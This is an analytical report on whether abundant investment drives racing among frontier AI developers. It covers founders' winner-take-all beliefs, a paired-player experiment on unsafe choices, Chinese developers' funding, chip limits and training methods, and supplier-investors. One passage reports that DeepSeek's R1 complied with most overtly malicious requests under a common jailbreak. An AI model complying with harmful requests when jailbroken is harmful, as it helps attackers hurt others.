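Some people argue that new entrants slow progress. Training a leading model costs so much that splitting money, chips and researchers among many companies may leave each with too little. Competition also lowers each company's expected profits, so investors may invest less. Much of the early progress in computing and telecommunications came from Bell Labs, which a telephone monopoly funded. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in contrast, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms speeds up the industry.

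Entrants diverted little money. Apart from Anthropic and xAI, the companies in the first table raised about $16 billion in total, roughly an eighth of OpenAI's March 2026 round. Anthropic had enough investors when it listed, but OpenAI fell short of its target that autumn and might have gained more from having fewer competitors.

Limited chip supply is a better argument for the slowdown, because more money does not quickly produce more chips. Thinking Machines has arranged a gigawatt of capacity, more than three times what OpenAI's Stargate project was operating in April 2026. Nvidia would provide about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion that Thinking Machines was discussing in September (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). If Nvidia would otherwise have sold those chips to a leading developer, the deal could slow the frontier even while it strengthens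 an entrant.

There is less evidence that competition made investors commit less money. OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations rose while new companies were entering, although they might have risen further without the new competition. Investors also hedge by backing rival developers. City AM reported that Sequoia, already a major backer of OpenAI, joined an Anthropic round in January 2026. Sequoia also owns shares in SSI. An investor with stakes in several developers can profit without knowing which one will win, so it has less reason to hold back when another contender appears.

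## Whether the belief that the winner takes all explains racing without cheap money

Years before investors offered them billions, some founders of AI companies already wanted to build powerful AI before their rivals did. If that ambition is enough to explain the racing, a fall in share prices would change little. We can judge this from what the leaders said and when, and from how developers with different sources of money behaved.

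### What the leaders said, and to whom

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for a lab whose mission would be to create the first general AI. The Verge (2026) lists the plan as Exhibit 5 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

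By September 2017 the founders were arguing over who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that it was the "highest stakes conversation" he and Brockman had ever had, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could create one, and Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk's terms would let Musk himself become a dictator. Both fears assume that whoever controls the first AGI could control everyone else, which is an extreme form of the winner-take-all belief.

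Anthropic made a commercial version of the argument in 2023, when it told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire (2023), which was relaying a TechCrunch report. It was then valued at $4.1 billion in a funding round that sought $300 million, and had raised about half of the $300 million. It hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend $1 billion in 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*.

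The heads of Google and Meta have argued that spending too little is riskier than spending too much. Sundar Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that under-investing was a much greater risk for Google than over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg said in a September 2025 podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was a higher risk for Meta if superintelligence came early.

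Anthropic says in its prospectus, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that it must have AI build better AI or lose to its rivals. It also warned investors that its safety work might let less careful rivals improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

| Statement | Date | Kind of evidence | What the speaker stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email to Musk | May 2015 | private email, released later | Musk's support for a new lab |
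| Sutskever and Brockman's email | September 2017 | private email, released through the lawsuit | a stronger position against Musk, at the risk of losing his money |
| Anthropic's pitch deck | 2023 | confidential sales document, known second-hand | up to $5 billion |
| Pichai's remark | July 2024 | public remark to analysts | approval for higher spending |
| Zuckerberg's remark | September 2025 | public remark in an interview | approval for higher spending, and recruits |
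| Anthropic's prospectus | October 2026 | filed with the US market regulator; the claim about losing to rivals is a paraphrase | a record share sale |

None of these is sworn testimony, although the emails later became evidence in a court case. The prospectus carries the most legal weight because investors can sue over false statements in it. Its facts are therefore more reliable than its predictions, since it is hard to prove that a forecast was insincere.

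### Why a believer would pay almost any price for money

Suppose a founder believes that the winning developer will be worth $20 trillion and all the others nothing. He thinks his company has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and that spending another $50 billion on chips would raise it to 25 per cent.

The company's expected value is $4 trillion without the money (20 per cent of $20 trillion) and $5 trillion with it. The founder gains as long as the present owners keep more than 80 per cent of the company, so he would sell up to 20 per cent for $50 billion. That is 0.4 per cent for each billion dollars, nearly six times the share Anthropic gave up per billion in November 2026.

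Suppose another founder expects several developers to prosper. Her company is worth $1 trillion, and she thinks $50 billion of chips would add $60 billion to its value. She would sell at most 5.7 per cent of the company to raise the money. If investors demanded 10 per cent, she would refuse, but the first founder would still consider that a bargain.

The first founder's decision to sell shares depends on how much he thinks the money improves his odds, not on the size of the prize. Whether the prize is $2 trillion or $200 trillion, the largest stake he would sell is 1 minus the ratio of his chance of winning without the money to his chance with it. If he expects his chance to fall to 2 per cent without the money, because his rivals are raising too, he would sell up to 90 per cent of the company to keep a 20 per cent chance.

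The prize does matter if he borrows. With the original odds, he would accept a $50 billion loan that required him to repay as much as $4 trillion if he won and nothing if he lost.

The danger of a catastrophe does not change the decision much. If the extra speed raised the chance of disaster from 10 to 15 per cent, the founder would still sell up to 15 per cent of the company. This calculation counts only the company's lost value, as a founder interested only in profit would. It also assumes that rivals do not raise more money. If they all raised $50 billion as well, everyone's chance of winning might end up where it started, and founders would own less of their companies.

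On this reasoning, a developer who believes the winner takes all would not slow down if capital became moderately more expensive, but would have to stop, however strong the belief, if nobody would invest at any price. The example also leaves out control of the company. According to OpenAI, its 2017 talks with Musk ended when the founders refused to give him full control.

### Whether the belief is a sales pitch

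Anthropic wrote its pitch deck and prospectus to sell shares, and shares are easier to sell when the company promises a decisive prize. Even Altman's 2015 email was partly a pitch, because he was trying to win over a billionaire who became OpenAI's largest early donor.

The timing of some announcements also invites suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus. Within days it published an essay warning that AI might soon design its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay "great marketing". Fortune reported that Anthropic's essay supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. A company risks little by making that offer while its rivals seem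 unlikely to accept.

Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raised the same doubt, on the grounds that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up. But it said Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere, partly because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years.

Statements are better evidence when the speaker risks something by making them. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman risked offending Musk, who was paying many of OpenAI's bills, by raising the possibility of an AGI dictatorship. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with it as a non-profit. They were also bargaining for shares and control, so their motives were mixed. On the same day they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. If Altman's co-founders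 were unsure of his motivation, outsiders should not be confident about it either.

Some of Amodei's statements don't fit a race at any cost. In a December 2025 interview with Fortune (2026), he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. That comparison also favoured Anthropic, which had fewer chips than OpenAI.

The funding market could also favor founders who sincerely believe that the winner takes all. Investors looking for a few enormous successes prefer founders who promise an enormous prize, so founders who believe in one raise more money and end up running the largest companies. If money then became scarce, these founders would still believe in the prize but would have less influence over how fast the frontier moved.

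### Developers that paid for themselves

Investors did not choose Pichai or Zuckerberg for their pitches, and their companies, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, had profits to spend. Capital spending took about a third of Alphabet's operating cash flow in 2023 and a little over half in 2025. At Meta it rose from about two-fifths to about three-fifths over the same period. Meta also borrowed heavily in late 2025, but its operating cash flow for the year still exceeded its capital spending. Yeni Şafak reported that by autumn 2026 both companies were seeking outside money for data centres, so the comparison works best before then.

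In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a capable conversational model, but largely kept it from the public. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google had ample money before and after ChatGPT's release, so its new urgency must have come from the rival product and what it might do to Google's search business.

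In the few documented cases, self-funded developers were not clearly more or less cautious than investor-funded ones once they were competing. Google was late with its safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as investor-funded xAI was with Grok 4. OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o, but outsiders do not know how long Google tested its own models.

Apple's operating cash flow in 2025 was close to Meta's, but Apple spent only about $13 billion on capital projects and agreed in January 2026 to use Google's Gemini models in Siri. Apple had plenty of money but did not become a frontier developer. Its leaders evidently valued owning the best model less than Zuckerberg did.

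This favours claim (b), that beliefs drive racing and money follows, over claim (a), that money intensifies racing, but only if the beliefs in (b) include more than winner-take-all. Pichai justified Google's spending partly by saying that surplus data centres would still be useful for its other businesses, an argument that holds even if ten companies share the market. Zuckerberg's worry about missing superintelligence is closer to a belief that the winner takes all.

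Google was rushing to answer OpenAI, which had received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and had spent heavily on computing. A developer that funds itself can therefore still be racing because of a rival's investors. Google's behaviour shows that a company can race without cheap money of its own, but not what would happen if no developer had any.

### What OpenAI planned before it had money

OpenAI's early history is a better test, because its founders held the belief while the organisation was fairly poor. In 2015 Musk urged Altman and Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide, according to The Verge (2024). He warned that a smaller sum would look paltry next to the resources of Google and Facebook. But Fortune (2024), citing OpenAI, reported that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90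 million from other donors.

OpenAI's founders did not at first think they needed vast sums. In an early email that OpenAI has published, one of them argued that the field lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computing clusters played "a less important role". By 2017 they wanted a for-profit company that could raise more money. In December 2018 Musk wrote that the effort needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft's first $1 billion arrived in July 2019, four years after Altman's email about beating Google.

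So the ambition and the plan to raise a great deal of money both came first. Racing, in the sense of going faster or testing less because of rivals, is harder to find in those years. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing and help. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 over fears of misuse, then released it in stages until November. The reports of hurried tests date from 2024 and 2025, after Microsoft had invested billions.

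In 2019 OpenAI believed that the winner would take all and had little money, yet it delayed GPT-2. This counts against the idea that the belief alone is enough to cause racing, but it is only one case. OpenAI also had little to lose by delaying, since it had no paying customers for GPT-2 and no rival was about to take them. By 2024 it had more money, more customers and closer rivals, and any of these could explain why its behavior changed.

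Anthropic also made its 2023 pitch before it raised most of its money, including the investment Amazon committed to that September. But Microsoft had reportedly just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, so investment in AI was already growing when Anthropic told investors what the winner would gain.

### An experiment with a prize for the winner

People may take risks in a race even when nobody offers them more capital. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and paired them to play rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

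In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players also earned the following amounts each round, in units worth two pence.

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | player 1, rival 1 | player 0.6, rival 2.4 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | player 2.4, rival 0.6 | player 2, rival 2 |

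The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after the fifth had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, or £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

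In the group with the highest maximum risk, two players who always chose safe would earn an average of 59 units each over the expected nine rounds, while two who always chose unsafe would earn 6.8. Participants in that group still chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the middle group, compared with 64 per cent in the group with the lowest risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not make people act more safely, and people's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings about rivals come from analyses designed afterwards, which are more likely to pick up chance patterns.

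The strongest of these findings is that people copied their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, depending on the statistical model. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, that means a 65 to 70 per cent chance of choosing it.

The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is much weaker than the title implies. In the most detailed model, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only after a round in which both players had chosen safe. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the model left out the player's first move. In simpler models, the estimate had the opposite sign. The detailed model also associates being ahead with more unsafe choices among players who had just chosen unsafe.

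The experiment differs from AI development in important ways, because players risked a couple of pounds and a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. It also cannot separate the effect of belief from that of money, because every pair competed for the same winner-take-all prize and nobody received extra funds to move faster. Varying how the players split the prize would test claim (b), and giving some players money to buy extra steps would test claim (a). The results do suggest that, with a winner-take-all prize, one careless player makes the other less careful.

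### Whether any winner has taken all

No developer has taken the whole market so far. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands repeatedly, and open models, many of them from Chinese companies, trail closed ones by only about four months. According to Yeni Şafak, the price of AI text processing fell 97 per cent between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced models may become harder to tell apart.

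Anthropic's 2023 prediction therefore looks wrong if "anyone" included OpenAI and Google, since the three companies were still overtaking one another in 2026. It looks better if Anthropic meant only newcomers, because no company founded after 2021 had set a record on the index by early September 2026.

Spending on AI models is more concentrated than their use. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers spent heavily on the models they considered best, though one platform may not represent the whole market.

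Such customers give a developer a reason to hurry even if no lead can last. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 per cent to 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz blamed partly on the quality of its models relative to rivals'. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI after Amodei had called for slower releases. Fear of losing customers this year is enough to explain that release.

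None of this refutes the belief, which concerns a level of AI that nobody has reached. A believer can accept that leads have been short-lived and still expect the first developer whose AI improves itself to pull ahead permanently. If that began to happen, one developer's lead on the index would keep growing instead of disappearing within months.

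## Chinese developers: racing with less money and fewer chips

China is the closest available test of whether developers race when money is scarce. Between 2023 and 2025, its developers had far less private capital than American ones, and US law kept the best chips from them. They still released strong models every few months and undercut each other's prices. Investors gave them much more money in 2026, so the earlier years are more useful evidence.

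### How scarce money and chips were

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The American total was 23 times as large, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out public money. Stanford HAI estimated that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is about $7.7 billion a year, which would cut the ratio to about 14. The funds probably invested more than that in recent years, but they back AI companies of every kind, few of which build frontier models.

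The large Chinese technology companies also spent less than their American counterparts. In February 2025 Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. Alphabet's capital spending was $91 billion in 2025 alone, more than both plans combined.

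In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips, and a year later the government barred that too. US-led rules also restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, and analysts say Chinese companies still often train models on American chips, according to Associated Press' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Part of the shortage was China's own choice. In August 2025 its internet regulator ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips, The Information reported.

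Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* described him turning investors away.

According to a leaked transcript of a four-hour investor meeting in 2026, Liang made the same point in more detail. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fan and Li (2026) reported, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that Liang had suspended a funding round partly out of frustration over the leak. His reaction suggests the meeting happened, though the transcript's wording may be unreliable.

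Liang says that DeepSeek works with a twentieth of America's compute and that four Huawei chips equal one from Nvidia, according to the translation in Wu's *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). Xataka's *Cuatro chips de Huawei por uno de Nvidia* reports his estimate that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. Huawei had apparently allotted DeepSeek 16,000, or 8 per cent of the 200,000, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The same article says Liang told investors that DeepSeek could also get "some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China.

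### The money that arrived in 2026

| Date | Developer | Deal | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot, maker of Kimi | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| January 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai), maker of GLM | Hong Kong listing, about $560 million | about $6.5 billion |
| January 2026 | MiniMax | Hong Kong listing, about $620 million | about $6.5 billion |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek | about $7.4 billion | over $52 billion |
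| November 2026 | DeepSeek | nearly $16 billion | about $90 billion |

DeepSeek was valued at $52 billion in June, according to a regulatory filing described in Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). Liang supplied 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion (Sinocism, 2026). The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that the outside investors, except for a state AI fund, got no votes and could not sell for five years.

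DeepSeek's second funding round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek was offering, and its terms were almost non-negotiable.

By the measures used earlier for Anthropic, this money was expensive and speculative. DeepSeek gave up about 1.1 per cent of the company for each $1 billion it raised, some 16 times what Anthropic gave up the same month. But its investors paid far more for each dollar of sales than Anthropic's did. In The Low Down's translated *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang hopes for "a few hundred million US dollars" from business customers in 2026. Even if he meant $900 million, the valuation was about 100 times that, compared with 18.5 times run-rate revenue for Anthropic. Speculative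 capital had therefore reached China's best-known developer by November.

It could not spend the money quickly. Liang said that his procurement department would do very well to spend 20 billion that year, presumably in yuan, because chips were hard to buy at a reasonable price. At that rate, the money from the two rounds would last nearly eight years. He also told investors that the company's existing capital already let it expand data labelling as fast as possible. This is one of the clearest cases among frontier developers of extra money making little difference in the short run.

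### Releases and prices

The main releases between January 2025 and April 2026 were as follows.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to April |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (January), V3 update (March), R1 update (May), V3.1 (August), V3.2 (trial version September, final December) | V4 (April) |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Max (January), Qwen3 (April), Qwen3-Max (September) | Qwen3.5 (February) |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 (January), K2 (July), K2 Thinking (November) | K2.5 (January) |
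| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 (July), GLM-4.6 (September), GLM-4.7 (December) | GLM-5 (February) |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B (April), MiMo-V2-Flash (December) | MiMo-V2-Pro (March) |

DeepSeek released models on six dates in 2025, as many as Anthropic did. All of these models built on V3, which DeepSeek had pre-trained in 2024, so it kept up this pace mainly through post-training, which costs less than pre-training.

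The timing of some releases suggests that developers were watching each other. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, the model that briefly wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off Nvidia's market value. Nine days later, on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that it beat DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek was in less of a hurry. ChinaTalk wrote that its researchers rarely work overtime and that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time". DeepSeek took fifteen months to get from R1 to V4. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that an attempt to train on Huawei chips had failed and delayed the next model. A shortage of usable chips therefore slowed DeepSeek regardless of what its rivals did.

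Competition was clearest in prices. In May 2024 DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens read and 2 yuan per million written for its V2 model. Within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices, one of Alibaba's by 97 per cent. DeepSeek cut its prices again in September 2025, by more than half. AFP described the V4 release as having "drastically reduced" costs, in a caption in trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*.

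DeepSeek may not have needed patient investors to cover losses from its price war, because its prices, unlike Uber's fares, seem to have covered the cost of serving paying customers. In February 2025 the company calculated that a day's use of its models would bring in $562,027 if everyone paid R1's prices, 545 per cent more than the cost of the chips. Actual revenue was much lower because many people used the models free or at a discount, and the calculation left out the cost of research.

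Scarce capital did not reduce the number of developers either. Liang told investors that China had far too many companies building foundation models and would end up with three or four. Huawei (2026), which sells chips to these companies, expects six or seven frontier developers in China over the next two years. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting scarce resources among many developers speeds up the race.

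### How far behind the leaders

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In its December 2025 report on trends, the UK AI Security Institute used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, a slightly different comparison because not all open models are Chinese.

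Epoch's September 2026 scores give a rough idea of how the gap changed. R1 scored 140 in January 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI's o1 became the first model to pass that level. Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5 passed that score, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took more than eight months to match GPT-5. Five weeks probably understates R1's lag, because Epoch's earlier estimate never put the gap below four months. A two-point error in a score could also move any of these figures by a month or two. But the gap appears to have widened while American developers were raising record sums.

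Rankings based on people's preferences make the gap look smaller. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that, on the same kind of measure, the lead of closed models over open ones had grown from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent. Voters who compare two chatbot answers may not notice differences that matter in long or difficult tasks. Liang's own estimates ranged from six months to two years within a single passage of the transcript.

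### How they trained with less

DeepSeek published most of its methods, which makes it the best example of how a developer can replace chips with engineering.

**Mixture-of-experts models.** A conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, uses all 405 billion. A mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks, and a small router picks a few blocks for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the Llama model took 30.8 million on somewhat better chips. Google researchers had used the idea years earlier. Its drawback is that the chips have to hold all the blocks in memory and constantly exchange data, which the H800's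 slow links made harder.

DeepSeek has reduced the memory and computation its models need for attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Attention requires storing a set of numbers for every earlier token. Based on the published designs, Llama 3.1 405B stores about 258,000 numbers per token, while DeepSeek-V3 stores about 35,000 because it compresses them and expands them again when needed. This lets the same chips serve more people. In V3.2, DeepSeek also stopped fully comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Instead, a quick first pass selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the full calculation. For the last token in a 128,000-token text, this cuts the number of full comparisons to about a sixtieth.

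**Low-precision training.** Developers commonly trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and half the traffic between chips. Eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek reduced the errors by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and by adding up the results at higher precision.

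DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, which usually cost far more. Once DeepSeek published its methods, richer developers could also use them on far more chips, so the methods could not close the gap between DeepSeek and those developers for long.

### What safety testing they publish

Chinese developers published less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones. DeepSeek's original R1 paper had almost nothing on safety, but the version published in *Nature* eight months later added a safety evaluation. Some Chinese developers signed safety commitments in 2024, though signing does not show what a company tested. Zhipu signed the commitments that governments and companies agreed in Seoul, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 companies that signed a Chinese set later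 that year.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that wants AI development to slow down, graded eight developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba | D− |

On this measure, the main divide was between three American developers and everyone else. Money does not explain this well, since Meta and xAI had far more of it than Zhipu or DeepSeek but were in the same group.

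The evidence about the models themselves is stronger. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when attacked with a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre's job includes assessing foreign competitors, so it had a stake in the result, but outsiders can repeat the test because DeepSeek's models are free to download.

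Outside evaluators can study an openly released Chinese model for as long as they like without permission, but they usually get it on release day, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. China also requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment, mostly about prohibited content, and developers do not normally publish the results. A lack of published documents is therefore weak evidence that a developer skipped testing. No Chinese developer is known to have published how long it tested its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether competition shortened the testing.

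Attitudes toward AI risk also varied. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reported that a senior DeepSeek researcher told a conference in Wuzhen of concerns about AI's impact. Yet the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four hours with investors, according to ChinaTalk. Huawei would sell more chips if Chinese developers built faster. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, argued in September 2026 that they should, and that they could not yet perceive the risks American developers report, according to Stan's *‘Speed up their pace’* (2026).

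### Whether the case shows that money is unnecessary

Before 2026, Chinese developers competed hard without abundant venture capital. They fought over prices and released models every few months, and several stayed in the race with a small fraction of the investment made in America. This is evidence against the strong form of claim (a), that money intensifies racing. The strong form holds that developers would not race at all without cheap capital.

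It gives little support to claim (b) either, because Liang does not seem to believe the race is winner-take-all. He wants to build AGI, but told investors that model companies could not take most of the profit and that the differences between them would come down to time and cost. Ordinary competition for customers is enough to explain the price war.

But no Chinese developer had set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by early September 2026. Their case shows that developers can race for second place on a modest budget, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could advance the frontier on one. Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said at a Beijing summit that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and could devote much of it to new research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*,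 2026).

### Whether followers live off the leaders' spending

A follower saves money because the leader has already shown what works. OpenAI's o1, for example, showed that reasoning models were worth building before DeepSeek released R1. The follower can also use distillation, training its model on a stronger model's outputs. It pays ordinary usage prices for those outputs and avoids the expense of the leader's long search for good answers.

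In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, they would have cost about $800,000 in total, a tiny fraction of the billions Anthropic spends on research. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter export controls, and outsiders have not been able to check its figures.

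Even on those figures, distillation cannot explain everything. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the developer with the strongest record of original work. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. Distillation does not explain DeepSeek's savings on attention or precision either.

If Chinese developers do depend on the leaders, a funding crash in the United States would slow them too, once they had caught up with what the leaders had already released. China's progress on small budgets would then be a poor guide to how fast the world's best models would improve without abundant capital.

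### Whether other backers replaced venture investors

DeepSeek had little venture capital before 2026, but it was not short of money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the export controls began, and no outside investors were demanding quick returns from DeepSeek. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi paid for their models with money from their other businesses, as Google and Meta did.

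The state also helped, although Liang told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". In March 2025, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including Hangzhou city funds. The national AI fund supplied only about 2 per cent of DeepSeek's first round, but state capital made up more than a fifth of the second, according to World Journal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) lists the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

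Chinese developers before 2026 are a test of racing with less capital from fewer sources, and some of that capital was unusually patient. DeepSeek now offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because its funding jumped while its founder kept control and chips stayed scarce. If its releases come no faster in 2027, chips are probably the limit. If they come faster only once Huawei can deliver training systems in volume, it will be hard to separate the effect of Huawei's chips from that of the investors' money that paid for them.

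## Investors who want influence, customers or supply rather than returns

DeepSeek's new shareholders include a cloud company, a battery maker and two state-owned telephone operators, which could all gain from its success even if its shares never rose. Many investors in American developers are in a similar position. An investor who cares only about returns stops buying when shares cost more than they seem to be worth. If a developer asks $100 for shares that everyone expects to be worth $80, a pension fund will refuse, but a chipmaker that expects $30 of extra profit from the developer's orders will still buy, because it gets $110 in value for its $100. If such investors supply much of the money, a loss of enthusiasm on the stock market may slow the race less than one would expect from claim (a), that money intensifies racing.

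### One dollar from a supplier and back

OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding on 27 February 2026, and other investors later brought the round to $122 billion. Amazon and Nvidia, which both supply OpenAI's computing, promised $80 billion of the initial $110 billion. The table gives the terms as Sci-Tech Today and GeekWire reported them.

| Investor | Amount | Computing attached |
|---|---|---|
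| Amazon | $50 billion | 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips; $100 billion more spending on Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion contract |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 3 for serving customers and 2 for training |
| SoftBank, a Japanese investment group | $30 billion | none reported |

According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US market regulator that day, the company agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on 31 March. It could buy the other $35 billion at any time, but had to do so once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. GeekWire found that it would also end if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended, and that Amazon had blacked out the milestones.

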